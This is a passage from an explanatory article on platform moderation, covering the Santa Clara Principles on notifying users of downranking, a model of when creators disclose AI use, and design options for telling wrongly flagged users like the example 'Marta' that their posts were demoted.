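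The Santa Clara Principles, which human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and later revised, support this separation. Under the revised version, platforms should notify users whose posts they downrank for breaking the rules. The notice should identify the post, the clause it broke and how the platform detected it. Platforms should also publish the key criteria and success rates of their automated systems, which would reveal more than some spam teams would like but much less than publishing the code. Platforms may make exceptions for spam, phishing or malware if their rules state those exceptions.

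The principles also call for appeals to be reviewed by a person who took no part in the original decision, and for letting authors submit more information. Under the principles, companies should prioritize appeals against the most severe penalties, such as removal and suspension, so an appeal against a demotion might have to wait. The principles suggest faster appeals for time-sensitive content. Twelve large companies, including Google, Meta and Twitter, have endorsed the principles since 2018, but only the revised version mentions downranking explicitly.

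### When creators admit to using AI

A platform could avoid some detection altogether if people said when they used AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model when creators would do so. Viewers value labelled AI work at only a fraction *f* of its quality *v*, which is the credibility discount. If a creator hides AI use and the platform detects it, viewers multiply the value by a further fraction *k*, the trust discount, and the platform can impose a penalty *p*, such as downranking. The chance of detection is *β*. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, which are the same either way, AI work is worth:

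disclosed: *f* × *v*

hidden: *β* × (*f* × *k* × *v* − *p*) + (1 − *β*) × *v*

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1), *f* is 0.7, and *k* and *β* are 0.8 and 0.6, the values Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations. Disclosed work is then worth 0.70. With no penalty, hidden work is worth slightly more, at 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.74. Any penalty above 0.06 makes disclosure the better choice.

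When AI work is of lower quality, the platform does best to punish hidden AI use enough to deter it. As quality improves, it should reduce the penalty and eventually drop it, because the penalty would suppress work that viewers enjoy. Requiring disclosure is more profitable than relying on detection alone only if AI work is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. The requirement always reduces both the amount of unlabelled AI work and creators' total profit.

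The penalty deters only creators who expect it, so a platform that keeps its rule secret loses the deterrent effect. In the model, publishing the rule would be enough to deter creators, but in practice they may stop believing in the penalty if they never hear of it being applied.

Wu and colleagues also assume that creators who don't use AI can always appeal successfully and lose nothing by it. This removes Marta's problem from the model, but creators can't appeal a demotion they don't know about. The detector in their examples wrongly flags 40% of human work, far more than the best commercial detectors do. If the platform secretly halved the value of each wrongly flagged post, the average value of human work would fall from 1 to 0.8. A penalty meant to discourage hidden AI use would then also give people less reason to do the work themselves.

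### Designs between silence and full disclosure

Platforms have several options between saying nothing and publishing everything.

| Design | What a spammer learns | What Marta gets |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed notice | The result of each test, but late | A chance to clear her record after most readers have moved on |
| Notice only to established accounts | Nothing on new accounts, everything on old ones | Immediate notice if her account qualifies |
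| Immediate notice with a reason but no threshold | Whether each post passed, and the type of evidence | Time to appeal and an idea of what to send |
| Filter chosen by readers | Little, unless the platform also sends a notice | A smaller loss of audience, possibly without knowing |

One possible compromise is to delay notice. A week's wait would stretch a search that needs seven posts in sequence to seven weeks, but a spammer could publish 100 variants on the same day and read all the results a week later. The delay would then help only if the platform had changed its filter in the meantime. Leaving people with outdated information also has risks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can respond only to an average of past filters, and finds that hiding the current one can make the designer's results worse.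 Late notice would still be useful on a platform that punishes repeated violations, since Marta could contest the first flag before it counted towards a penalty on her account.

A platform could tell only established accounts that they have been demoted, under a rule much like X's for its Under the Hood tool. This would keep the information from spammers who open accounts in bulk, but they could buy old accounts, and genuine new users would have to wait. In the loan simulation, secrecy did the most harm to people with few contacts, and new users have few contacts to learn from.

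Platforms could decide whether to withhold notice of demotion based on what an account does, regardless of the account's age. If 200 accounts post the same link within a minute, the platform has evidence of an organised operation that doesn't depend on writing style, unlike a high score from an AI detector. Nicholas wants outside researchers to have independent access to data on the posts and users that platforms shadow ban, which would help identify ordinary people whom a platform had treated as spammers.

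For everyone else, the best of these designs is immediate notice that gives the reason but not the threshold, because only this design reliably reaches a wrongly flagged newcomer while people might still read her post. The platform can decide how specific the reason should be. Telling Marta that her wording was the problem helps her choose the right evidence, but a bot's owner who is told that it replied within two seconds mainly learns to make it wait longer, perhaps ten seconds.

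Letting readers choose their own filters is the most direct answer to the editorial argument, because readers then decide what they want to see. But much depends on the default setting. When Instagram introduced a control for sensitive content in 2021, users could allow it, limit it or limit it even more, and "limit" was the default. Gillespie notes that this revealed Instagram was already reducing such content for everyone. If only 5% of readers changed a similar setting for AI content, the platform would still be deciding for the other 95%. Even with such a setting, Marta would need a notice to learn that the platform's software had misclassified her post.
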